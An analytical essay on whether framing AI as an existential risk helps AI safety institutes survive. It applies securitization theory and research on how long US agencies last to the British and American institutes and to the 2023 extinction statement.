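# How existential risk framing affects the political durability of AI safety institutions

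## What is existential risk framing, and what counts as a lasting institution?

AI safety institutions are public bodies, or standing arrangements between states, that test, monitor or regulate advanced artificial intelligence for dangerous behaviour or misuse. The first two date from November 2023, when Britain opened its institute and the United States announced one, a few months after hundreds of researchers and company heads publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Both countries have since changed government and dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Existential risk framing means presenting AI policy mainly as protection against a catastrophe of that size, rather than against present harms, crime or foreign rivals. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this framing helps such bodies last, partly because they use the words "existential" and "lasting" loosely.

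### Existential risk, sudden and gradual

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which counts a risk as existential if it threatens either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential for a good future. The second category includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates forever, reaches an advanced state that is irreparably bad, or reaches a good one and then ruins it. A war whose survivors never rebuilt would qualify. Bostrom remarked that most discussion considered only extinction.

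The argument depends mainly on the size of the possible loss. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which leaves room for about 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) then saves, on average, a hundred million lives. Someone who accepts this reasoning, including the premise that lives not yet begun count as much as present ones, has reason to act on a very unlikely danger. This also makes the case awkward in politics, because years without a catastrophe do not refute it and officials can never show that they prevented one.

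Most people picture such a catastrophe as sudden. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an artificial superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability, causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. The standard example is Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. The philosopher Toby Ord makes suddenness part of the concept by treating an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Bostrom's definition concerns only where humanity ends up, so a slow decline could also satisfy it.

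Kasirzadeh's alternative is the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions wear down markets, democratic institutions and public trust over many years, until a fairly ordinary shock sets off an irreversible collapse. As a thought experiment, Kasirzadeh describes a world in 2035 where forged video is almost impossible to tell from real footage, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments of every kind watch their citizens, and trading algorithms turn market dips into crashes. None of these would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to contain. Kasirzadeh leaves open how anyone would recognise the critical threshold before crossing it.

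The distinction affects what an institution is for. A government that fears only a sudden takeover can leave bias, fraud and disinformation to other agencies and keep a small team of specialists on the most advanced models. On the accumulative account, those everyday harms are part of the existential danger, so an institute that stops working on them neglects part of that danger, even if it keeps testing carefully for superintelligence.

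### One danger, four descriptions

In the study of communication, framing means picking out some features of a situation and making them stand out, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy (Robert Entman, *Framing*, 1993). A frame need not contain all four. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it. When the same option was described as 400 deaths, 22 per cent did. Entman argues that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, though no frame works on everybody.

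Suppose an AI model gives someone with little training real help in making a dangerous pathogen. An official could describe this as an extinction risk. The worry would then be an engineered pandemic without limit, its source would be the growing capability of AI itself, and the natural remedy would be worldwide. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, put AI-made bioweapons on a list of pathways to "societal-scale risks".

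Officials who treat the same model as a national security threat will look for a hostile state or a terrorist group, and for a remedy in the intelligence services and the defence ministry. The American government's testing centre now works largely on these terms. In its list of duties, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, biosecurity stands among the "demonstrable risks" that the centre should examine for their bearing on national security. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre.)

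Under a crime frame, the culprit is only an offender for the police to catch. Britain adopted this frame for some of its work when it gave its institute a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Under a product safety frame, the model is defective, the developer is at fault for releasing it without adequate tests, and the remedies are those a regulator would demand of a car maker: standards, inspections, recalls and damages. The pathogen is equally deadly under every frame, but the frames differ in which department takes charge and what would count as solving the problem.

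Real speeches mix these framings. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which announced Britain's AI safety institute in October 2023, then prime minister Rishi Sunak (2023) spoke of chemical and biological weapons, terrorists, fraud and child abuse before he raised the possibility of humanity losing control of AI altogether. He called that last danger unlikely and told listeners not to lose sleep over it. Existential framing is thus a matter of emphasis, and people can reasonably dispute how existential the framing was when a given body was founded.

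### The 2023 extinction statement

The clearest example of existential risk framing is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, which reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement made news because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu, professors at Chinese universities and Kasirzadeh also signed. The leaders of Meta did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

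The May statement was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the trade publication CIO Dive judged that it "fell flat", partly because some executives found it vague. Yet the letter was more specific than the May statement, because it asked companies to stop doing something. A chief executive could sign the statement and carry on as before, which is probably why some of them signed.

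In Entman's terms, the sentence defines a problem and ranks its importance, but it contains no cause and no remedy beyond "mitigating", so politicians could attach their own. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September, then urged members to adopt the AI Act quickly and proposed a global scientific panel like the one on climate change. Sunak quoted the same words six weeks later, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and would build the capacity to test models instead. These quotations, by leaders with opposite instincts about regulation, did much to make the sentence the standard example of existential framing.

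### What a safety institute does

Sunak's institute, UK AISI, grew out of a government taskforce set up in April 2023. It opened on 2 November that year, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, in which staff give a model many tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves, especially where it might help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The institutes also conduct research, help to write technical standards, and connect governments, companies and scientists at home and abroad. They had no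 earlier body to copy, and UK AISI wrote a year after its launch that there had been "no playbook".

The European Union's AI Office, created in early 2024, also evaluates models, but it has a much wider job because it regulates the AI market across the Union. This difference in scope matters when judging which institutions last.

### Five tests of durability

"Durable" here means able to survive changes of government and public mood. An institution can be durable in some respects and not in others, so it helps to ask five questions.

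| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Existence | Does the body, or a clear successor, still operate? |
| Mandate | Does it still work on the dangers its founders named? |
| Money | Does it have enough, for long enough, to do that work? |
| Independence | Can it choose what to test, and publish unwelcome findings, without leave from ministers or companies? |
| Powers | Can it compel anyone to do anything? |

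Whether an institution still exists is the easiest sign of durability to check and often the least informative. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) presented the change as a sign that the Trump administration put innovation first. Chris MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the old core mission as continuing under a new name. The two readings are compatible, since the centre still exists but its mandate has changed. Under its latest title, CAISSI, it is inviting comments until February 2027 on NIST draft guidance about measuring how much AI boosts a user's abilities. Its official list of duties includes protecting American firms from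 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, but omits both extinction and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight in ways people cannot readily correct.

The British case shows the same split. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* set a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control over AI. In February 2025 a new government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. David Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it had stopped watching for social harms and no longer appeared to focus on runaway AI, though its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had always been security. The government confirmed that the institute would not work on bias, but the claim about runaway AI rests on Meyer's reading of an announcement, which is weak evidence of what the institute's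 researchers actually do.

A body's funding also doesn't reliably indicate its legal powers. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American one's at $10 million for 2024 and 2025, although the two have equally little legal force. The EU's AI Office began with €46.5 million in setup money and the authority to regulate. Because a body that never had powers cannot lose them, this test has to consider the powers it started with as well as any later change.

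Independence is the hardest to observe from outside. An institute that cannot demand access to a model depends on the company's goodwill, and Sunak presented Britain's "privileged access" as an achievement. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts worry the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute could keep its name, remit and budget but soften its findings to protect its access, and the public might never find out.

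The same questions apply to arrangements between states. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It still has ten members, including Kenya, South Korea and the European Union, and they met in Seoul in 2026 (UK AISI, 2026). Legislation can especially help an institution continue to exist. A House Science Committee bill (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a national AI centre within NIST, whereas the department's own decisions shaped the present centre.

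### Quick commitments, fragile bodies

Advocates of existential framing believe that it gets governments to commit quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's release, Hendrycks argued that it was "not too early" to set up institutions before the risks arrived. The British institute opened five months after the statement, but Britain had already announced its taskforce, with an initial £100 million, in April 2023, a month before the statement. The statement therefore cannot have prompted that funding, though the framing may have helped, since warnings about extinction were already circulating that spring.

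Others argue that commitments won through existential risk framing are easily undone. Rishi Sunak's warnings drew immediate ridicule, with The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggesting "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the British prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported other critics' objection that speculative catastrophes were drawing attention away from harms already under way. The framing can also shrink the coalition that might defend an institution later. Tying AI safety to existential risk troubles researchers who build reliable systems but do not share that outlook, according to *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the technical literature. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

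None of this measures whether institutions survive. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares manifestos, finds that the existential account presents the future as largely settled and so narrows the range of policies people consider. It finds the same problem in manifestos that call for faster AI development and in those that stress present injustice, so the problem is a poor reason to single out existential framing.

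Both claims could be true, and securitization theory, which studies how audiences come to accept an issue as a security threat, gives some reason to expect that they are. It is hard to separate the effect of the framing from that of elections, because the British and American institutes each came under a new government within fifteen months of their founding. Those governments might have renamed and redirected the institutes whatever their founders had said about existential risk.

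## What does securitization theory predict?

Securitization theory suggests how a warning could win governments over quickly but lead to weak institutions. Its founding text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School. They argued that an issue, however dangerous, becomes a security matter only when someone with enough standing presents it as a threat to survival and the people whose consent matters agree.

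### From a warning to emergency powers

A securitizing actor, usually a government, claims that something people value faces an existential threat. The theory calls the thing under threat the referent object, which can be a state, a nation or, at the widest, humanity. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor gains licence for extraordinary measures, which the 1998 book describes as "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). If the audience rejects the claim, the attempt remains only a securitizing move, according to E-International Relations' introduction to the theory.

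"Existential" has a looser meaning in securitization theory than in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. A state that loses its sovereignty counts as having ceased to exist, even if every citizen survives.

In spring 2020, for example, ministers and their scientific advisers warned that a new virus would overwhelm hospitals and kill large numbers of people. Most legislators and voters believed them, and governments closed schools and confined people to their homes, which hardly any health ministry could have done a year earlier. Influenza also kills many people every winter, but few officials present it as a threat to survival, so the ordinary health service handles it.

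Securitization theory emphasizes speech because it draws on an idea from the philosophy of language, that saying certain words performs an act. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (Wæver, 1995) compares "security" with a bet, a promise or the naming of a ship. An official who calls something a security problem thereby claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Wæver also likened this claim to raising a bet, because it puts the government's standing at stake. Even after a successful appeal to national security, a government usually loses some prestige because it had to resort to special means, and a failed appeal makes people doubt the government itself. Small states therefore often avoid using the label for problems they can do nothing about, as Finland did with the Soviet Union.

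When a politician justifies a new AI institute by warning of extinction, the institute's standing depends partly on whether people keep believing the warning. They may stop believing it for reasons unrelated to the quality of the institute's work.

### Wæver's case for less security

Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary bargaining and administration. The slogan "less security, more politics!" came from Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the regime, which gave them a pretext for repression. West German leaders such as Willy Brandt tried to remove that pretext by reassuring them. Wæver thought this policy had softened the Eastern regimes, though it did not directly bring about the revolutions of 1989. Those came when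 the ruling elites lost faith in their own story, so nobody was willing to issue the usual call to order.

Wæver's discussion of the environment is a closer parallel to AI. In the 1980s, some campaigners wanted to call pollution and climate change security threats because the word "security" mobilises people. Wæver, drawing on several other scholars, thought this was a bad idea because environmental damage is mostly unintended, whereas security practice developed to deal with hostile intent. The label also invites a centralised state response and encourages people to blame other countries when their own factories are part of the cause. Wæver preferred Buzan's suggestion to treat the environment as part of economics, so that producers and tax officials would have to include the damage in their ordinary accounts.

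Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the Copenhagen School also worried that treating an issue as a security threat could lead to escalating emergency measures outside legal and political limits. It gives the "security dilemma" as the classic example, in which one state arms itself for protection, its neighbours cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive, and their precautions leave everyone less secure.

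These objections fit some AI dangers better than others. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen intends harm, and police and intelligence agencies know how to pursue such people. An AI system that escapes its developers' control has no obvious enemy behind it, and the developer may be a prized domestic company. If Wæver is right about how the security label works, misuse should fit the work of security agencies much better than loss of control does.

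Wæver conceded that securitization might sometimes be necessary, for instance to contain a return of rivalry between European powers after the Cold War. He preferred ordinary politics because of the effects securitization usually has, so an AI catastrophe that really was imminent might be an exception.

### Who has to be convinced, and by what?

Many scholars think the Copenhagen School put too much weight on the speech itself. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* describes the objection that the original theory treats the audience as a passive recipient that only says yes or no. Real audiences have their own interests and disagree with each other. For an AI institute, the audience might be voters, the legislators who approve its budget, treasury officials, or the company executives who decide whether it may test their models. The same speech might alarm voters and irritate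 executives.

Others argue that practice can securitize an issue without any speech. If an agency screens AI models every week for their ability to help with weapons, and shares the results only with people who hold security clearances, AI has become a security matter for that agency, whatever ministers say in public. This complicates any study that relies on documents, because an institute's new name might signal a change of direction or might only reflect what its staff were already doing.

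These objections don't refute the basic mechanism, but they weaken the link between rhetoric and outcome. To show that existential framing made an institution strong or fragile, researchers have to identify the audience that mattered and show that the framing influenced it.

### Managing a risk instead of fighting a threat

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Olaf Corry argued that much talk of danger follows a different logic from the one the Copenhagen School described. Threats are direct causes of harm, such as an approaching army, while risks are conditions that make harm possible. Corry's example was climate change, which some scholars had described as securitized although it mostly prompted long-term precaution. He considered "riskification" separate from securitization, though later writers often call it risk-based securitization.

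The table uses a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues to compare what each approach justifies. The last column adds the example of an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen.

| Approach | How people describe the problem | What it justifies | The pathogen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Seizing the model without a public hearing |
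| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precaution, safety margins and lasting oversight | Testing every such model before release, year after year |
| Ordinary politics | A matter that officials can measure and adjust | Trade-offs against other goods | Weighing the danger against the model's value to medicine |

An emergency is supposed to end, and when it does, people may reasonably ask why the body created to handle it still exists. Risk has no expected end, so an office that checks aircraft or medicines does not have to justify itself after a year without disasters, since preventing them is its job. One would therefore expect bodies built on risk management to last longer than bodies built on alarm.

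But a routine institution that alarms nobody can also have nobody to defend it when ministers want savings, and it is harder to win support for precaution than for rescue. The risk approach can also harm the wider public by making insecurity feel permanent and spreading surveillance into everyday life. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) makes a version of this criticism, so Corry, who introduced the risk logic, was also wary of it.

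### Humanity and the nation as rivals

Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which both the threat and the thing it endangers (the referent object) are larger than any one state. This was a change for Wæver, who had written in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state and has no real tradition outside it. Even in the later work, Buzan and Wæver thought that states and civilisations made more durable referent objects than humanity. One reason may be that rivals help a nation's members feel that they belong together, and humanity has no rivals.

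In his dissertation *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2023) offered a theory of why great powers fail to unite against shared dangers. No world government can act for humanity, so the great powers decide collectively whether to treat a danger as a threat to everyone. Their leaders hear two competing accounts, one in which humanity must be protected from the technology and one in which the nation must be protected from its rivals. Sears argued that when the two conflict, great powers usually put the nation first because they fear their rivals more than the shared danger. In his theory, the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

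One of Sears's cases is the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work and inspect for violations, no great power could veto the penalties, and the Americans would give up their bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Leaders on both sides could see that atomic war endangered everyone, but they feared each other more. Each side feared that the other would exploit the transition, so the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

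Sears's other two cases were the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014, and the AI case was still unfolding when Sears finished the dissertation. Three cases are few for a theory with three variables. Sears also asked whether states take extraordinary action for human survival, and a small testing institute that lasted for decades would hardly count as extraordinary. The theory therefore applies more directly to which institutions governments are willing to create than to how long those institutions last.

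The two accounts don't always conflict. States first gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons, and only then negotiated the treaty that banned them. Writing about nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones (2025) notes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that national and existential security are often intertwined, since a state cannot survive the collapse of civilisation.

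Hobson and Corry object to Sears on different grounds, in a response to a 2020 article that proposed "existential security", a policy framework with humankind as the thing to protect. They praised Sears for being the first in the study of existential risk to use an explicit theory of security, but doubted that the logic of security would stay the same when applied to the planet instead of the nation. They asked who would define humanity and who would decide what protecting it requires. Powerful people have often used the word "humanity" to exclude others, by classing them with nature as "savages". Hobson and Corry feared that existential security could in practice mean a global security elite acting through the existing hierarchy of states. Their extreme example is Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against destructive technologies.

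This argument is about legitimacy, but it also affects durability, because governments that did not help found an institution have less reason to support it if they think "humanity" means the interests of a few rich countries. Hobson and Corry offer no evidence that this has happened to an AI institution, and an institute that tests models has nothing like the powers they fear.

### Threat and risk in American documents

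In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for these approaches in 25 American "speech acts", their term for documents and statements by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which appeared together. They found both the language of threat and the language of risk among the government texts. Two texts followed neither pattern and treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

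The clearest contrast is between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress.

| Share of all codings in the document | Biden's order (2023) | Commission's report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also contains 696 references to China. Across the whole collection, passages about regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Risk" was only about three times as common as "threat" overall, so its frequency does not fully explain the difference.

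Part of the contrast is unsurprising, because an executive order that instructs civilian agencies will mention regulation and a commission on national security will mention the military. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job shapes its language. They also considered whether the governing party mattered, since threat language came mostly from Trump's first term and risk language from Biden's, but judged the evidence inconclusive.

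They conclude that managing risks, rather than identifying enemies, allows more sustainable and cooperative policy. They base this on the theory and the language of the documents, and did not track which institutions survived. Their leading example of risk language fits the claim poorly. Biden's order, which required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. One order cannot refute the argument, especially as a new president can revoke any predecessor's order, but risk language evidently does not protect a measure by itself.

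Their remarks about what needs securitizing are more useful. Reporting rules like those in Biden's order resemble what governments already demand of drug companies and aircraft makers, so ordinary politics can produce them. A system in which the state registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. By that standard, a testing institute without legal powers does not need an emergency to justify it. Its founders may move faster and get more attention by invoking extinction risk, but they take on the risks of Wæver's bet without gaining extraordinary powers.

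### The same words for different things

Even when governments agree that AI is a security matter, they may not mean the same thing by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They divided the texts into overlapping stretches of 15 words and measured which terms kept company with "safety" (in Chinese *anquan*, which also means security). Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words x and y share a stretch with how often they would do so by chance:

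NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x,y) is the share of stretches that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together no more often than chance, and a score of 1 means they only appear together.

In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), and in the Chinese texts it was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments use the same word but regulate different things. The EU certifies a product, much as it would a medical device, while the United States manages the reliability of systems sector by sector and China supervises services and their content to maintain social order. Guo and Zhang suggest that international coordination fails partly because of this difference, even when the parties sincerely want to cooperate.

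The European result rests on far more evidence than the American one. "Robustness" appears in only 15 of the 15-word stretches taken from the American texts, a count that a single use of the word would produce. The wider pattern is more convincing. Certification bodies and technical documentation dominate the European network, employment and finance are prominent in the American one, and the labelling of generated content is central to the Chinese one. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may not match regulators' daily practice.

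International consensus on the phrase "AI safety" therefore guarantees little for an institution with that phrase in its name, because governments can sign the same declaration and then set up bodies with different jobs.

### The extinction statement as a securitizing move

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement has several of the parts that the theory requires, but it proposes no extraordinary measure. The securitizing actors were the organisers and signatories, who had scientific and commercial authority but no state power. The threat was extinction, and the referent object was humanity. The audience was presumably governments and the public worldwide.

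Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the 2023 sentence as threat-based macrosecuritization, because it combines an existential danger with urgency and a comparison to nuclear war. They put the longer statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, in the risk-based category, because those statements call for research and prudent international governance. The threat-based label seems only half right for the 2023 sentence, which describes the threat in the language of risk management ("mitigating", "societal-scale risks") and also compares AI with pandemics, which governments handle partly through permanent health agencies.

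Politicians repeated the statement, but this is weak evidence that they accepted it, because von der Leyen and Sunak each attached it to plans already under way. No major government suspended ordinary rules, took control of AI laboratories or halted development in response. By the strict 1998 standard, the statement was a securitizing move that won wide attention but did not securitize AI.

The institutes founded that November fit this reading, since testing and research are ways of managing risk. Their founders invoked extinction to convey urgency, then set up bodies that worked much like laboratories. This mismatch might make the institutes vulnerable, because people who expected them to avert a catastrophe could grow impatient with technical reports. It might equally protect them, since their work would still make sense to a minister who had never believed AI could cause extinction.

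Several signatories were also in the unusual position of warning against a danger they were helping to create, because they ran the companies building the technology. A sceptical audience could suspect them of seeking prestige or favourable rules, and that suspicion could spread to any public body that depended on their cooperation.

### Four predictions that could prove false

The following predictions are inferences from securitization theory, which was not designed to predict what happens to public agencies. Some of them could be wrong even if others are right.

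Institutions that depend on alarm for support should weaken as the alarm fades. If years pass without a catastrophe, they should lose money, staff or parts of their mandate, while institutions with routine duties that other officials rely on should be more stable. The prediction fails if institutions founded amid extinction warnings keep their resources through several quiet years, or if those with ordinary regulatory origins shrink just as quickly.

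Securitization theory predicts that governments will shift from protecting humanity to protecting the nation, especially while the United States and China are rivals. They would then favour work on weapons, cyberattacks and foreign competitors, and misuse would stay on the agenda longer than loss of control. A government that treated AI as a contest between powers but still gave its institute more money and authority to study loss of control would be strong evidence against this prediction.

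Warnings that an audience rejects should harm the institutions linked to them. Wæver's account of the failed bet implies that politicians who dismiss talk of extinction will also distrust the bodies that grew out of it. Opponents citing the warnings as a reason to cut or rename an institute would support this prediction. If politicians who mocked the warnings later funded the same institute and strengthened its powers, that would be evidence against it. A cut that follows a change of government is weak evidence for the prediction, because elections change many policies at once.

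Securitization theory predicts that arrangements between states will remain modest unless the great powers come to fear the same thing. Countries may keep meeting and comparing test methods under shared terms, but binding obligations should be rare, and the main rivals should stay outside or commit to little. The clearest refutation would be a standing body with inspection powers that the United States and China both accepted while their rivalry continued.

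## What keeps a public body alive after the alarm fades?

Political scientists who study government agencies mostly pay little attention to the speeches that launched them. Their rival explanation to securitization theory is that a body lasts if the law makes it hard to close and if people outside it would lose something by its closure. On this view, existential framing might win an AI institute its first budget but would have little effect on whether it survived a change of government.

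### The issue-attention cycle

Both accounts assume that public attention moves on. The standard description of how this happens comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, who thought that American interest in a problem rises and falls in a regular pattern, whether or not the problem itself is getting worse. The cycle has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are often worse now than they will be when people start to care.
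2. A dramatic event, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, brings alarmed discovery. Alarm comes with enthusiasm, because politicians promise that the country can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People realise what a solution would cost. It may need large sacrifices, and part of the problem may come from arrangements that benefit millions, as smog comes from cars that people like to drive.
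4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some push the subject out of their minds and others get bored, while a newer issue enters its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. It still gets more than it did before the public discovered it.

Downs did not think every problem went through this cycle. The problems most likely to do so hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack the drama to hold an audience. Extinction from AI only partly fits this description. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, but nobody is suffering from it now, so daily experience gives people even less reason to think about it than about poverty. AI does benefit powerful companies and many users. But the subject is dramatic, and each alarming incident can revive interest in it.

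Downs also made a claim that contradicts the first prediction drawn from securitization theory, that bodies built on alarm weaken as it fades. He wrote that the programmes and agencies governments create during the second stage "almost always persist" and often have some effect after public attention has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up in 1964 for President Johnson's War on Poverty and still operating in 1972. But President Nixon began dismantling the office the next year, Congress replaced it with a smaller agency in 1975, and that agency closed in 1981. Head Start, the preschool programme the office launched, outlived it by decades because another department had taken it over.

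### How often American agencies end

Early statistics seemed to support Downs's impression. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had ended. But he counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that began and ended between those years.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this bias by using the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period 251 of them, or 59 per cent, had ended (the article misprints this as 62). Lewis counted an agency as surviving if it only changed its name or moved whole to another department, and as terminated if it lost its name, place and functions, even though another agency usually took over some of its staff and work. By this rule the American AI Safety Institute survived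 its renaming in 2025, though the directory might not have listed an office that small.

Lewis then estimated each agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model takes a baseline rate that depends on the agency's age and multiplies it according to the agency's features and the politics of the year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

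Most of the x terms equal 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and each β measures that feature's effect. For creation by statute, β is −0.73. Since exp(−0.73) is about 0.48, agencies that Congress created by law ended at roughly half the rate of those that presidents or departments created on their own authority. The rate was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, probably because an agency's supporters then had nowhere to block its closure. It more than tripled when control of both passed from one party to the other.

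So an agency is most at risk after its founders lose an election. Lewis did not measure public attention, and a party may find it easier to close an agency that voters have forgotten. Still, the party effect is large enough that the AI institutes' troubles after 2024 are roughly what one would expect for any young agency when a new party takes power.

### Protection from the president

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked whether agencies last longer when Congress shields them from the president. The reasoning is that presidents pull ordinary agencies towards their own preferences, which gives Congress a reason to close them, while shielded agencies should stay closer to what the median member of Congress wants. Using almost the same list of agencies, Lewis estimated the chance that each kind would last fifty years.

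| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from ordinary White House budget review | about 60% | about 20% |
| A regulatory role | about 48% | about 25% |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | about 35% | about 25% |

Agencies whose governing boards had to include members of both parties were more than twice as likely as others to last that long. Creation by statute raised the chance of survival by 20 to 30 percentage points. Being run by a commission, taken alone, made agencies less durable, perhaps because commissions have a reputation for slowness that makes them easy targets.

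The fifty-year odds come largely from the model, because only agencies created in 1946 or 1947 could have reached fifty by the end of the data. The result for fixed terms is statistically weak. Lewis assumed that shielded agencies make policies Congress likes, but could not measure this. The odds might reflect the kind of issue that persuades legislators to build a strong agency, rather than the shielding itself, although Lewis controlled for an agency's function and for whether government was divided when the agency was created.

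Congress can still close an agency that is protected from the president. It founded the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise its own members on new technologies. The office was outside White House budget review, which put it in the group with the best odds of survival, and its board was divided equally between the parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority, wanting to show that it would cut Congress's own spending first, ended the office's funding of about $20 million a year. The office closed, but Congress never repealed the statute, so the office still exists on paper decades after its last employee left.

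### Who would miss it?

Lewis had no direct measure of how much support an agency had from outside government. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* focuses on that support, tracing what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. Its cases include taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading and government procurement. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old alliance of interests around a policy and lead people to build businesses, careers or habits around the new policy, which gives those people a reason to defend it. Political scientists call this positive policy feedback.

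A policy can last without a lasting agency behind it, as airline deregulation shows. After Congress freed fares and routes in 1978, new airlines entered the market and old ones rebuilt their networks, so a return to fixed fares would have hurt companies that had invested on the assumption that fares would stay free. The reform lasted, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set fares, closed in 1985 because it had nothing left to do. This matters to anyone who cares more about safe AI than about the survival of a particular institute.

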